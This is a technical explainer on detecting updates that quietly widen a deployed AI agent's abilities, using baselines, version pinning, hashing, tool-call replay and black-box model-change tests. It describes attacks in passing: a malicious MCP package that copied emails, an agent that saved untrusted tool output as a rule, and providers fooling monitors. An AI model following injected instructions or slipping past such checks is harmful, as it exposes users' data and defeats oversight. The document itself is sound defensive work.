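# Detecting releases that quietly widen what a deployed AI system can do

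## What it means for a release to widen a system

A deployed AI system consists of an AI model, the program that runs it, the tools it can call, and its permissions over files, accounts and money. Companies use these systems to answer customers, write software and process expenses, and update them often. Most updates fix faults or improve quality. Some also let the system do something it could not do before, such as read another folder or send data to a new address. If the people who approved the earlier version don't learn of the change, they become responsible for a system they did not approve.

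To catch such releases, a reviewer has to compare what the old and new versions can do. Software teams more often have a colleague read the lines of text that differ between versions. This works badly for AI systems, partly because much of what determines their behaviour is outside any text the team controls.

### The parts of a system, and who can change them

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an employee who asks an AI agent (a model that plans its own steps and chooses its own tools) to submit the receipts from a business trip. The model reads the photographed receipts and sorts the expenses, and its instructions might require it to flag anything over a hundred dollars. Without tools, it could read the receipts but not file them. The data it can open also depends on where it runs, since a laptop inside a company network holds different data from a personal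 phone.

The scaffold, which many engineers call the harness, is the program around the model. It builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls, keeps its memory and applies approval rules. *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, 2026) describes a harness for programmers that assembles the context, exposes the tools, runs the agent's loop and interprets its tool calls. Interpreting the calls matters because a language model only produces text, and a tool call is text in an agreed form that does nothing until the scaffold acts on it. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (United Nations University, 2026) also counts operational configuration as part of the harness, including how long the model reasons before it answers.

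The model learns of each tool through a tool definition, which gives the tool's name, a description and a list of accepted arguments. Developers used to write a separate link for every outside service. In late 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), now a common standard by which AI applications find and call tools on outside servers. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains that the application contains a client, which requests a list of what a server offers, and the server returns its tools, data sources and prompt templates. This list can change later, and the MCP specification says that a server that supports change notices should send one to every client that has subscribed to them. A connector is a packaged link between an AI assistant and an outside service such as Slack or Dropbox, and it usually exposes several tools.

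These parts have different owners, so a system can change even when its operator releases nothing. The model, for example, belongs to its maker. A program that requests "mistral-medium-latest" from the French company Mistral gets a newer model as soon as one reaches general availability, and Mistral's *Model lifecycle policy* warns that this can cause "silent updates in model behavior". An operator can avoid these updates by requesting a fixed version number.

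The scaffold often comes from a supplier as well. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a run of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes, none of them to the model. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort, made a caching change with a fault that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and added a line to the standing instructions that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, which other developers use to build agents. All three made the product worse and none, as far as Anthropic reported, let it do anything new. But a change that gave the product new abilities would reach those developers by the same route, and the caching fault had passed human and automated code review and several layers of testing.

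Whoever runs the server controls the tool definitions, and connectors change often after approval. Several parties control permissions. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* separates who may use an app, which actions it may take, when ChatGPT must ask first, and what the outside service has granted. An administrator can also select "Enable all new actions" for actions an app gains later, which approves tools before they are written.

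A system can change without any outside party acting. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that stores untrusted tool output as a rule for later use. The agent then follows an instruction that no developer wrote, with the access its user had already granted.

### Reach, competence, permission and authority

The reach of a deployed system is the set of effects it can bring about, given its model, scaffold, tools and permissions. Reading a file, sending an email and paying out a refund are all effects. The set includes effects the system could produce but never has.

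Competence is what the model can work out and carry through, whatever its permissions. A hotel guest who knows how to drive has that skill whether or not anyone lends them a car. A permission is an action that the surrounding system directly allows, such as opening room 214 with the guest's key card. Authority covers every effect the guest can cause through such permissions, including through other people. If guests may phone reception, and the receptionist will fetch a bag from the locked store for any caller who gives a room number, then the guest has the authority to get a bag out of the store even though their key card doesn't open it.

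The distinction between permission and authority comes from computer security, especially the work of Mark Miller. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro illustrate it with two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read /etc/passwd, a file that lists a computer's user accounts, and Bob does not. If Alice is allowed to talk to Bob and sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without permission. That authority depends on both the arrangement of permissions and Alice's behavior. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, including Miller, later proposed formal definitions of both terms in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016).

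Programmers still confuse permission with authority. *Permity* (Nicol, 2026) proposed merging the two words, and in the mailing-list thread it started, Alan Karp replied with the example of a web server. Only the server and its administrator have permission to read the file that holds a home page, but any visitor can see the contents because the server displays them. Someone who looked only at permissions might wrongly think the file was a safe place for secrets. Karp also pointed out that authority changes when the program at the other end changes its behaviour, even if the permission to call it stays the same, and this point matters most for releases. If the hotel tells its receptionist to start charging taxis to guests' rooms, every guest gains authority, though no key card changes. Miller added that permission never exceeds authority. A list of permissions can therefore leave out some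 of a system's authority, and it usually will.

A system's reach includes both its authority and its competence, so a new model alone can extend it. Under the same permissions, a stronger model may complete a sequence of steps at which the old one always failed, and the effects at the end of that sequence are new in practice. Comparing authority alone would miss those effects, though there is a reason to do it. A weak model is a poor safeguard, because an attacker who hides instructions in an email can supply a plan the model would never have formed. Zhang and Zhang also separate competence from authority, and argue that an agent should not get wider authority just for being more competent. They still advise measuring the agent again after a change of model.

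### The subset test

Let R₁ be the reach of the old version and R₂ the reach of the new one. The release widens the system if R₂ ⊈ R₁, that is, if the new version can bring about at least one effect that the old version could not.

A release can also leave a system's reach unchanged, shrink it, or expand it in one place while shrinking it in another. For example, a release might remove an assistant's web access but let it delete calendar entries. That release counts as a widening no matter how much it removes, because losing one effect doesn't make another acceptable. Widening isn't a fault in itself, and many new features are meant to widen a system. The test only identifies releases that somebody ought to make a decision about.

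*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) applies a test of the same form to just the arguments a tool accepts. Some arguments carry authority, meaning they determine such things as what the tool acts on or where data goes. A new version passes if it allows no combination of values for these arguments that the old version ruled out. Because the scope is narrower, a program can often check this. The paper acknowledges that the test misses cases where a server keeps its argument list but changes what it does with a call.

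Nobody can list everything a real system could do. Miller and Shapiro observe that one cannot in general predict whether Bob will ever gain access to a file, but that a cautious upper limit can still be used to reliably rule access out or leave it as a possibility. Comparing two versions by their upper limits can miss a widening. Suppose a reviewer knows only that each version might be able to read any file on a disk. If version 1 actually had a route to only one folder, version 2 could widen the system a great deal without exceeding the old limit. An upper limit is enough only if someone approved the limit itself, which is the idea behind Zhang and Zhang's fixed ceiling on authority. Otherwise the reviewer needs to know what the old version could actually do.

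### Why the size of a change misleads

One of the real changes that Ameur and colleagues checked by hand was to Firecrawl, a service that collects web pages. A new release added an argument called webhookUrl, which holds a web address for the service to send data to. Every call written for the old version still works, so the release passes a compatibility check. The change adds only one entry to the text of the argument list, but it creates a new way for data to leave the system.

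An even smaller edit was used to steal email. The email company Postmark warned that someone had published a fake MCP package in its name, built trust over 15 versions, and then, in version 1.0.16, begun sending hidden copies of users' emails to an outside server. According to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*, the publisher had copied the genuine code and added one line.

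A large code change, by contrast, may not widen a system at all. Kling (2026) used AI coding agents to translate parts of the JavaScript engine in Ladybird, a web browser, into the programming language Rust. This produced about 25,000 lines in two weeks, and the new code had to give output byte-for-byte identical to the old code's. Ranking changes by line count would put this one far above the theft of the emails, even though the translation was meant to leave the program's behavior unchanged.

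Agent scaffolds go through the same kind of rewrite. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to Rust. Willison (2026) then searched an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found an unreleased version of Bun and the names of 563 Rust source files. Willison concluded that the rewrite was already running on millions of devices, and praised the result as "boring".

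In August 2026, GitHub (2026) announced in one line of its weekly news that its command-line coding agent now runs on a Rust runtime, and presented the change as a speed improvement. The same list announced defaultPermissionMode, a setting that determines the permission mode in which each new session starts. The setting takes only a few characters to turn on, but it affects what the agent may do far more directly than the runtime change does.

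Rewrites are still unsafe to ignore, because one can contain a real widening somewhere in its thousands of lines, where a reader is least likely to find it. The number of changed lines is poor evidence of whether a release widens the system.

### What makes a widening quiet

A widening is quiet if the people who approved the earlier version receive no notice of it, are not asked to approve the system again, or receive a notice that omits the new effect. This applies whether or not anyone intended to hide the change. The false Postmark package hid its purpose. Mistral publishes its warning about aliases, but a general warning that behaviour may change does not identify the effects a particular update has added.

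Re-approval means asking the person who granted access to confirm it after a change. Web browsers do a version of this when they disable an extension because an update added a permission. Ameur and colleagues looked for something similar in eight products that connect to MCP servers or scan them. They could determine the behaviour of only six, and none of those asked for re-approval when a tool the user had approved began to accept more inputs.

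ChatGPT, which was not in that survey, has stricter controls on the custom servers that companies add. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT* describes a "frozen" snapshot of the approved tools and their inputs. New actions stay off until an administrator enables them, and changes to existing actions appear as a marked-up comparison. But OpenAI does not alert administrators when an app needs review, so they have to check. The snapshot also covers only the tools and their inputs. The code behind them runs on someone else's server, and the server's owner can change it at any time.

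### The refund agent

In this invented example, a shop uses an AI agent to answer complaints and pay refunds, and keeps its customer records in a folder called crm/. In version 1, the agent reads files under crm/tickets/, replies only to the customer named on the ticket, and pays refunds without human sign-off for orders totalling €50 or less. Version 2 makes four changes.

| Part | Version 1 | Version 2 |
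|---|---|---|
| Model | An earlier snapshot (a fixed, dated copy of the model) | A new snapshot |
| Tool definition for replies | The customer on the ticket is the only recipient | An optional "cc" argument |
| Permission to read files | crm/tickets/ | All of crm/, including crm/payments/ |
| Refund check in the scaffold | No sign-off if the order total is at most €50 | No sign-off if each item is at most €50 |

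## Recording what is running and noticing unannounced changes

A reviewer can compare a new version with an old one only if somebody recorded the old one. That record, made when people approve a version, is the baseline. Software teams already keep every past state of their own code, but an agent's model, tool definitions and permissions mostly sit on other companies' servers, where the old state disappears once the owner replaces it. The baseline therefore has to include copies of them taken on the day of approval.

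### The baseline record

For the refund agent, the record might look like this:

| Field | What to record | Refund agent, version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The identifier of one fixed snapshot, plus settings such as reasoning effort | A dated snapshot with default settings |
| System prompt | The full text of the standing instructions, as the model receives it | How to answer complaints, and the refund rules |
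| Tool definitions | Names, descriptions and arguments exactly as the server returned them | Read a ticket, reply to its customer, pay a refund |
| Permission scopes | Every folder, account and action that the surrounding systems allow | Read crm/tickets/, send replies, pay refunds |
| Credentials | The account behind each key and everything that account may do, but not the key itself | One mail account and one refunds account |
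| Network access | Every address the system can contact | The mail server and the payment provider |
| Sub-agents | Other agents it can pass work to, each with its own record | None |
| Approval mode | Which actions wait for a person | Refunds on orders above €50 |
| Dependencies | Exact versions of the scaffold, its libraries, the tool servers and whatever those load | The scaffold's version and a full list of its libraries |

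The record should include the full text of the system prompt, because a short edit can change the system's behavior a lot and may come from someone with no authority to make it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached people using the chatbot Grok on X. Its maker, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

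Once the texts are on file, they are easy to compare. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude chat product on one long page. In *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, Willison (2026) had a coding agent split that page into separate files with dated revisions, then used them to write notes on what changed between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The credentials field should list everything an account is permitted to do, including actions that no current tool offers. If the refunds account can also pay suppliers, a later release could add a tool for that without anyone granting a new permission. The record should also include a copy of any memory the agent keeps between sessions, because the agent may have saved rules there.

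### Pinning and hashing

Recording an exact version is of little use if the system can fetch a different one tomorrow. Pinning means configuring the system to request one exact version until a person changes the request.

A model's name alone doesn't always show whether its version is fixed. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, while the similar-looking claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that version. To keep the older model fixed, a developer has to request claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* said that aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release, which leaves little time for testing. Google Cloud's aliases for its Gemini models work like Mistral's.

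A moving alias can hide the replacement of the entire model. The refund agent's configuration file would contain the same alias before and after the replacement, so a text comparison would find no changed lines.

A fixed identifier also leaves some gaps. Anthropic promises not to change a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or configuration under an existing ID, although the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change. Anthropic describes the resulting differences as minor, but the classifiers block some requests and answers, so a looser classifier would let through things the old one stopped. Every ID also has a retirement date, so pinning one only postpones a change of model.

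An operator can also record a hash of text and files. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, which is 64 characters for the common function SHA-256. The same file always produces the same string, and changing even one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The shop can store the hash of each approved tool definition, recompute it whenever the agent connects to the tool server, and refuse to start the agent if the hashes differ.

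The program should put each definition into a standard form before hashing it, for example by sorting the fields alphabetically, so that a harmless change of order doesn't set off an alarm. It should also keep the full text, because comparing hashes shows that a definition changed but not what changed.

### Dependencies of dependencies

A hash can reveal changes only in the data used to compute it. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example involving Agent Skills, which are folders of instructions and files that an agent loads when a task needs them. In the example, a user authorises version 1.3 of a Skill called invoice-pay to make one payment to a supplier. The Skill relies on a helper, bank-wire, without fixing its version. When bank-wire moves from 2.1 to 2.2, the new version contacts an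 analytics service and changes who receives the money. The folder the user approved has not changed, so its signature is still valid.

Hashing a longer list of parts would help, but the list may omit something, such as a package that a script downloads at runtime. The list also doesn't record how the parts connect, so it would look the same whether a Skill called a package directly or through a restricted helper. A check made when the Skill loads would also miss parts that arrive later.

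Zhu and Wang's system, ClosureBound, records the whole dependency closure: everything the Skill depends on, everything those things depend on, and so on to the end. It stores the closure as a graph. The nodes are Skills, instructions, files, packages, tools, models, services and "effect contracts", which set out what outside effects a part may have. Each node carries its address, exact version and content hash, along with evidence for them. Each edge has a type, such as "imports" or "invokes". Apart from an extra step for dependencies that form loops, the fingerprint of the graph is

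ρ = H(root, sorted node hashes, sorted edge hashes)

where H is the hash function and the root is the Skill the user approved. Sorting means that the order in which the program found the parts makes no difference. A changed part or connection gives a new ρ. ClosureBound ties the user's permission to one value of ρ, works out the graph again just before each payment or other protected effect, and refuses or asks for new approval if the value has changed.

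The hard part is finding all the components. Zhu and Wang examined 549 public Skills. Of the 526 that came with extra files, only 21 named every extra file by its exact path. Across the whole collection, 67 Skills had links leading outside their own folders, and none listed its dependencies in its descriptive header.

Remote services are harder still, because the program behind a web address can change while the address stays the same. If a service can't prove which deployment it is running, ClosureBound can record only the address and the declared contract, and an operator has to decide whether that is enough. Zhu and Wang tested a small reference version on 40 fixed cases, without any live services, so it is unclear how often ordinary updates would interrupt real users.

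### How much changes after approval

This record-keeping is justified because approved tools change often. According to PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, 931 of 2,517 connectors (37%) changed in some way between mid-May and the end of June 2026. All of them were already live when tracking began.

PromptArmor, which sells monitoring for this problem, gives a headline rate of one change every nine minutes. That rate covers all connectors together, so it sounds worse than it is for any one customer. Over six weeks it comes to about 6,700 changes, an average of fewer than three per connector. The changes were unevenly spread, with Datadog's connectors alone accounting for 310.

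The changes also differ greatly in importance. Vendors added 1,686 tools to existing connectors, rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions and changed the accepted inputs of 664 tools. A closer comparison is needed to tell whether an altered definition grants more. Clear widenings were rarer. PromptArmor found 21 read-only connectors that gained tools for creating, editing or deleting content, and 12 individual tools that went from read-only to able to write. Those 21 connectors are less than 1% of the total, but whoever approved them had agreed to connectors that could not alter their data. Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24, with the number that could write rising from 3 to 10 and the number marked as destructive from zero to 4.

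A baseline that held only tool definitions would have missed another change. ChatGPT gained a field that lets a connector place instructions directly in the model's context, and the number of connectors using it rose from zero in early May to 283 by the end of June. Aleph's connector used it to ask agents to call a feedback tool whenever a result was wrong or incomplete. PromptArmor points out that this feedback could contain sensitive data the user was working with. The baseline should include these instructions too.

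*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often servers change in the official MCP registry, a public directory where developers list their servers. Kraishan downloaded the whole registry in August 2026, when it held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. For the 8,900 servers with more than one version, Kraishan compared the description, the packages to install and the network addresses in each version with those in the next, making 37,160 comparisons. Of these servers, 51.1% had changes in at least one of the three, and 40.6% had what Kraishan calls a silent change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the description or the destination behind them changed.

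The 40.6% includes every server that rewrote its description (36.4%), because that change counts as silent by definition. The 370 servers (4.2%) that kept their name but moved an address to a different host are more worrying. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine moves, but a user who has already installed such a server gets no notice, and the registry can't distinguish a move from a takeover. Kraishan recommends that clients pin the host and the package hash at first use and alert the user if either changes.

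The census also understates change because the registry does not version tool definitions, and none of its 72,606 records contains one. A server could add a tool for deleting files without changing its registry entry, so an operator who wants a history of tool definitions has to keep their own.

Kraishan also used a scanner to check the source code of 14,353 servers for security weaknesses, then reviewed 294 of its findings by hand. Only 56% were real. The share ranged from 93% for dependencies without a fixed version to 17% for command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on the server. The drift figures come from comparing registry records directly, so the scanner's errors don't affect them. But those errors are a reason for caution about another result, that servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious security finding.

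### The postmark-mcp update

Most of these changes are probably innocent, but the fake Postmark package copied users' emails to an outside server. Koi, the security company that discovered the theft, traced it to line 231 of version 1.0.16. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also lists that version as the first malicious one. The Hacker News (2025) dates the release to September 17, 2025.

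Koi reports that nothing else changed in that version. If so, the tool's name, description and arguments stayed the same, and a hash of its definition would still have matched the baseline, although a hash of the package would not. An operator who had pinned version 1.0.15 would have stayed safe until someone changed the pin to a later version. The developer later deleted the package from npm, the public store for JavaScript packages, but this did not remove the copies people had already installed.

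The package's history and the number of stolen emails are less certain. Koi says the package earned its users' trust over time, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) gives September 15 as the upload date, two days before the malicious release. If that date is right, users had at most two days to come to trust the fifteen clean versions. Koi guessed that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, based on 1,500 downloads a week. The email company Paubox puts total downloads at 1,643, which would fit a package available for only a week or two.

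### Replaying calls to a tool

Hashing works only on things the operator can get a copy of. If a tool runs on someone else's server, the operator can still call it and check whether it answers as it used to. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this. When an operator approves a tool, the system generates test calls from the tool's list of arguments, including extreme values and optional fields, and stores the answers. Later it repeats a random selection of those calls. Before comparing the answers, it removes details that always change, such as timestamps and request numbers.

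ProbeID scores each difference from 0 to 1 and averages the scores over m calls. It accepts the tool if

average difference ≤ s + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

Here s is the tool's normal variation when it gets the same call twice, and δ is the accepted chance of error, which Chen and colleagues set at 5%. The square root allows for an unlucky choice of calls. This allowance is about 0.24 for 32 calls and 0.06 for 512, so a tool that normally gives constant answers can start giving wrong ones on 5% of inputs and still pass after 512 calls. With a single call, the allowance is larger than 1, so the tool always passes.

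To find out how much real tools drift, Chen and colleagues recorded 59 read-only tools on 16 published MCP servers, then repeated the same calls eleven times over eleven weeks. They had pinned every server, and no recorded version number changed, but seven tools still drifted beyond their own normal variation.

Three of the seven tools report weather data, so their answers should change. Another recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation. Its difference score rose from 0.10 after one day to 1.00 after 55 days. The researchers attribute the rise to the service the tool queries, but they have not found the cause. The other three, two file-system tools and a demonstration tool, changed when the researchers reinstalled the tools' servers under the same version numbers. Those servers rely on a toolkit that accepts many versions of an input-checking library, and the reinstalled library worded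 its error messages differently. This is a harmless example of the same problem as the unpinned bank-wire helper.

The researchers found no malice in the seven changes, and nothing they report suggests that a tool gained a new effect. The study is good evidence that pinning a version number doesn't keep a tool's behaviour constant, but it offers little evidence of how often tools' capabilities widen.

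It also shows how easily replays produce false alarms. If the team had counted every change, it would have flagged 12 tools after one day, though only 4 had actually drifted. By the last two replays the raw count was 10, and the researchers excluded three of these tools as measurement faults. Two had only ever returned connection errors. The third lists the folders a file server may access, and it began to show an extra one because of a renamed folder on the testing machine. The extra folder would have looked to a reviewer just like a widened permission.

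Chen and colleagues then applied a fixed acceptance rule to the final replay, with at most 32 calls per tool. The rule rejected three of the seven changed tools and one tool that had timed out. It accepted the other four changed tools, but three of those had only one stored call, so the rule could not have rejected them.

More test calls help only if they trigger the altered behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers replaced tools on four servers with corrupted copies and gave an agent 16 tasks. The agent received at least one wrong value in 15 tasks without ProbeID and in 9 with it, even though ProbeID made about 500 test calls for each decision. The remaining errors came from two tools. One calculates a property of a table of numbers that the user has stored under a name, but every test call named a nonexistent table, so the real and corrupted tools returned the same error. A stricter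 comparison, which treats any difference in an answer as a complete mismatch, did about as well with a fifteenth of the calls.

ProbeID also can't detect an effect that leaves the answer unchanged. An email tool that still reports "sent" but now copies the message to a thief will pass. The test calls have to be safe to repeat. The shop could replay requests to read a ticket, but it would need a test copy of the payment system to replay refunds.

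### Testing a model from outside

The tests compare samples of many answers rather than single answers, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. This happens even at temperature 0, a setting at which a model should always choose its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Small differences in hardware, or in the other requests a server is handling, can change the result.

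The cheapest one uses token probabilities, which some services return along with the text. In Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability tracking, a program sends the letter "x", asks for a single token, and records the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the leading candidates. After N requests in each of two periods it calculates

S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i in the two periods, and n is the number of tokens. To judge whether S is large, the program pools all 2N results, splits them at random into two equal groups and calculates S again, many times over. If the random splits almost never produce a value as large as the real one, the model or something around it has probably changed.

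In tests on five small models, this method detected changes as slight as one step of further training, though it had more trouble with a lighter form of training called LoRA. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. But only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many model providers, returned the probabilities. (An endpoint is an address at which a provider serves a model.)

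Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, so the 37 changes are unconfirmed.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a later method that needs only the model's ordinary output. They search for prompts at which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. At temperature 0, most prompts keep producing the same token even after a small change to the model. A tied prompt sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other, but a very small change to the model can break the tie so that only one appears. To find tied prompts, they send many short random prompts three times each and keep those that get different answers. This took fewer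 than 1,500 requests on most of the services they tested.

A single prompt with two equally likely output tokens gives only weak evidence of a change, because three requests will all return the same token with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4 even if nothing has changed. The method therefore averages over five prompts, with three requests each. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year.

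The researchers tried it on 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight changes, counting only those that lasted at least four days. One matches an entry in the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, on January 29, 2026. The requested name included a version number, so an operator who never read the changelog could reasonably have believed the model was pinned.

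*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a heavier test, called Stability Monitor. For each measurement, it makes 800 short requests, converts the answers into lists of numbers, and calculates how far their distribution has moved from the baseline. It adds up the evidence over successive measurements, so a small shift can eventually trigger an alarm. In controlled trials, it detected a new model, a new model version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the next measurement. It took 18 measurements to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

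Many alarms will have nothing to do with a new model. In December 2025 Stability Monitor flagged the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. A month earlier, Stability Monitor had flagged another provider, DeepInfra, at almost every measurement. DeepInfra was serving a model developed by Moonshot, and Moonshot's own endpoint for that model showed no changes.

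A provider could also evade these tests by recognising the test prompts and answering them as the old model would. But the tests cost only a few dollars a year, a small expense for an operator who mainly wants to learn of ordinary model replacements. An alarm shows only that the outputs have shifted, so the shop would next run behavioural tests on the refund agent, and perhaps require human sign-off for every refund until it has the results.

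## Working out what a change can affect

Once a reviewer has a baseline, they can list every field in which the new version differs from the approved one. They then need to know which checks each difference could affect. Repeating every check for every release is slow, and checking only the edited part misses effects elsewhere. Software engineers deal with this through change-impact analysis, which identifies the parts of a system and the tests that a given change can affect.

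### Tracing a change through ordinary code

Ren, Shah and colleagues (2003), in *Chianti*, present a tool that does this for programs written in Java. Java code consists mostly of methods, which are named blocks of instructions that can call one another. The tool takes the old program, the new program and their tests, and works in four steps:

1. It splits the edit into small "atomic" changes of twelve kinds, such as adding an empty method or changing the body of an existing one.
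2. For each test, it builds a call graph, a map of the methods the test might run and which of them call which.
3. It marks a test as affected if the old graph contains a method that the edit changed or deleted, or a call that now leads to a different method.
4. For each affected test, it lists the atomic changes that could have altered the result.

Leaving out the redirected calls, the rule in step 3 is

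affected tests = { t : N(t) ∩ (C ∪ D) ≠ ∅ }

where N(t) is the set of methods in the old graph of test t, C is the set of changed methods and D the set of deleted ones. The rule doesn't mention added methods, because an existing test can reach one only through a changed method or a redirected call.

Redirected calls are easy to miss when reading code. Suppose a program has a method that accepts any customer, and a programmer adds another with the same name that accepts only business customers. An existing line that passes in a business customer will now run the new method, although nobody edited that line.

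Ren and colleagues tried the tool on six months of changes to Daikon, a program that grew from 48,000 to 82,000 lines in that time. On average, a set of changes affected 62.4% of the tests, so a little over a third would not have needed rerunning. The tool was much better at narrowing down causes, since only 5.9% of the atomic changes could have influenced a given affected test. The number of atomic changes in a period ranged from 31 to 11,887, but the share of affected tests stayed between 44% and 80% in 18 of the 20 periods.

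In one week, 212 atomic changes affected no tests because the project had no tests that ran the changed code, not because the changes were harmless.

### Safe test selection

*Analyzing Regression Test Selection Techniques* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1996) sets a standard for leaving tests out. It calls a test "modification-revealing" if the old and new programs give different outputs on it. A selection method is safe if it picks every such test, whatever the program, the change and the set of tests. Running every test is safe, but it doesn't reduce the amount of testing.

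No algorithm can identify exactly the revealing tests in every case. A safe method therefore selects a larger group that is certain to contain them, such as all tests that run new or changed code or used to run deleted code. This guarantee holds only if nothing but the code changes. For example, Rothermel and Harrold note that if a program moves to a computer with less memory, a test may fail without running any changed code. They also warn about programs that behave differently from one run to the next.

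Even a safe method chooses only among existing tests, which often don't cover a widening. The refund agent's version 1 tests can't include the "cc" argument, because version 1 didn't have it. So a reviewer should also use the analysis to find where new tests are needed. The tests also have to record effects, such as every address the agent wrote to.

### Changes to an AI system

A call graph doesn't show all of an AI system's dependencies, because text influences the model and permissions determine which of its actions succeed. The table gives the comparisons for each type of change. Behavioural tests run the agent on a task and record what it does.

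| What changed | What it can affect | Comparison to make |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Everything the agent does | All behavioural tests, and a search for differences nobody thought to test |
| System prompt | Everything done by an agent that receives the prompt | All behavioural tests of that agent |
| Tool description | When and how the model uses this tool or others | Old and new definitions, then behavioural tests of every agent offered the tool |
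| Tool arguments | What the tool acts on and where it sends data | Old and new accepted values, the permissions behind the tool, then behavioural tests |
| Permission scope | Which actions succeed, alone or in combination | Old and new permissions, then behavioural tests in which the agent could use them |
| Scaffold code | Any limit, check or tool call that runs through the changed code | Old and new code, plus behavioural tests if the model receives something different |
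| Memory | Every later session that loads the saved text | Old and new entries, then behavioural tests with the new memory loaded |
| Approval default | Which actions go ahead without a person | Old and new lists of actions that need sign-off, then behavioural tests involving those actions |

One edit can belong in several rows. A change to scaffold code that rewrites the system prompt, for example, needs both comparisons.

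Tracing can still save some work in systems made of several agents. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend retesting an updated prompt and any prompts that depend on its output. After a change of model, they recommend retesting every prompt.

### Why tracing weakens at the model

Every behavioural test runs the model, so a new model can affect all of them, and a safe test selection method has to select them all. Likewise, a change to an agent's system prompt can affect every test of that agent. Engineers can often show that a changed function in ordinary code has no connection to a given test, but nobody has a reliable way to show that a changed sentence in a prompt has no influence on a given task.

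A small edit can affect a system's performance on many kinds of task. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent on 500 software-repair tasks before and after its developers revised the instructions for submitting finished work. The share of problems it solved fell from 56.4% to 50.6%, and it did worse on 28 of 52 groups of similar tasks. In another comparison, a different model raised the share from 56.4% to 63.4%, but performance still fell in 13 of the 52 groups. Some of these declines are probably due to chance, because the groups averaged about ten tasks and one extra failure was enough to count as a decline. A reviewer checking whether a release widens what a system can do should also study the groups that improved, because an agent that completes a task it used to fail may produce a new effect.

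Muse and colleagues' method runs a few tasks from each group on the new version and ranks the groups by how likely performance on them is to have got worse. The ranking helps a team decide what to run first, but it isn't safe selection, because a low-ranked group may still have changed.

The model's answers also vary from run to run, which breaks the condition that everything else stays the same. The reviewer therefore has to repeat each test and compare how often each effect occurs.

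Permission and code checks don't run the model, so tracing can still show that they don't need to be rerun. If the hashes of everything except the model match the baseline, the earlier results of those checks still hold.

A team can also do the reverse and test new code while holding the model's answers constant. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) describe a program that records each model call, tool call and routing decision in an agent's run. The program can then replay the recorded model answers while a changed tool runs for real. In one of their six test incidents, an agent had based the size of a refund on the order's ID number. The replay test failed on the original tool and passed once the tool had a cap on refunds.

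Chawla and Koul then made 192 small alterations to the corrected tools. Their tests caught every alteration that let the recorded unsafe action through again. But the recorded inputs could not have revealed 110 of the alterations, so a team needs recordings of many different cases. The incidents were small and used a simulated model. A recorded answer is useful only if the model would still receive the same input, so if new scaffold code changes the prompt, the team has to run the model again.

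### Separating the causes when several parts change

Comparing the old version with the new one gives the total effect of a release, but it doesn't identify which change caused it. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) shows this problem in an analysis of 166 runs of coding agents. Scaffolds appeared to account for 38% of the variation in ability, but 93 models had run in only one scaffold and 39 scaffolds had been used with only one model. Among the runs with enough overlap to separate the two effects, the scaffold accounted for 14% of the variation and the model for 81%.

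The simplest solution is to change one part at a time. Badagi and colleagues advise testing a new model with the existing prompts first, and changing the prompts only once those results are stable. This separates the effect of the new model from the effect of the new prompts, but it doesn't show whether the new prompts would have had the same effect on the old model.

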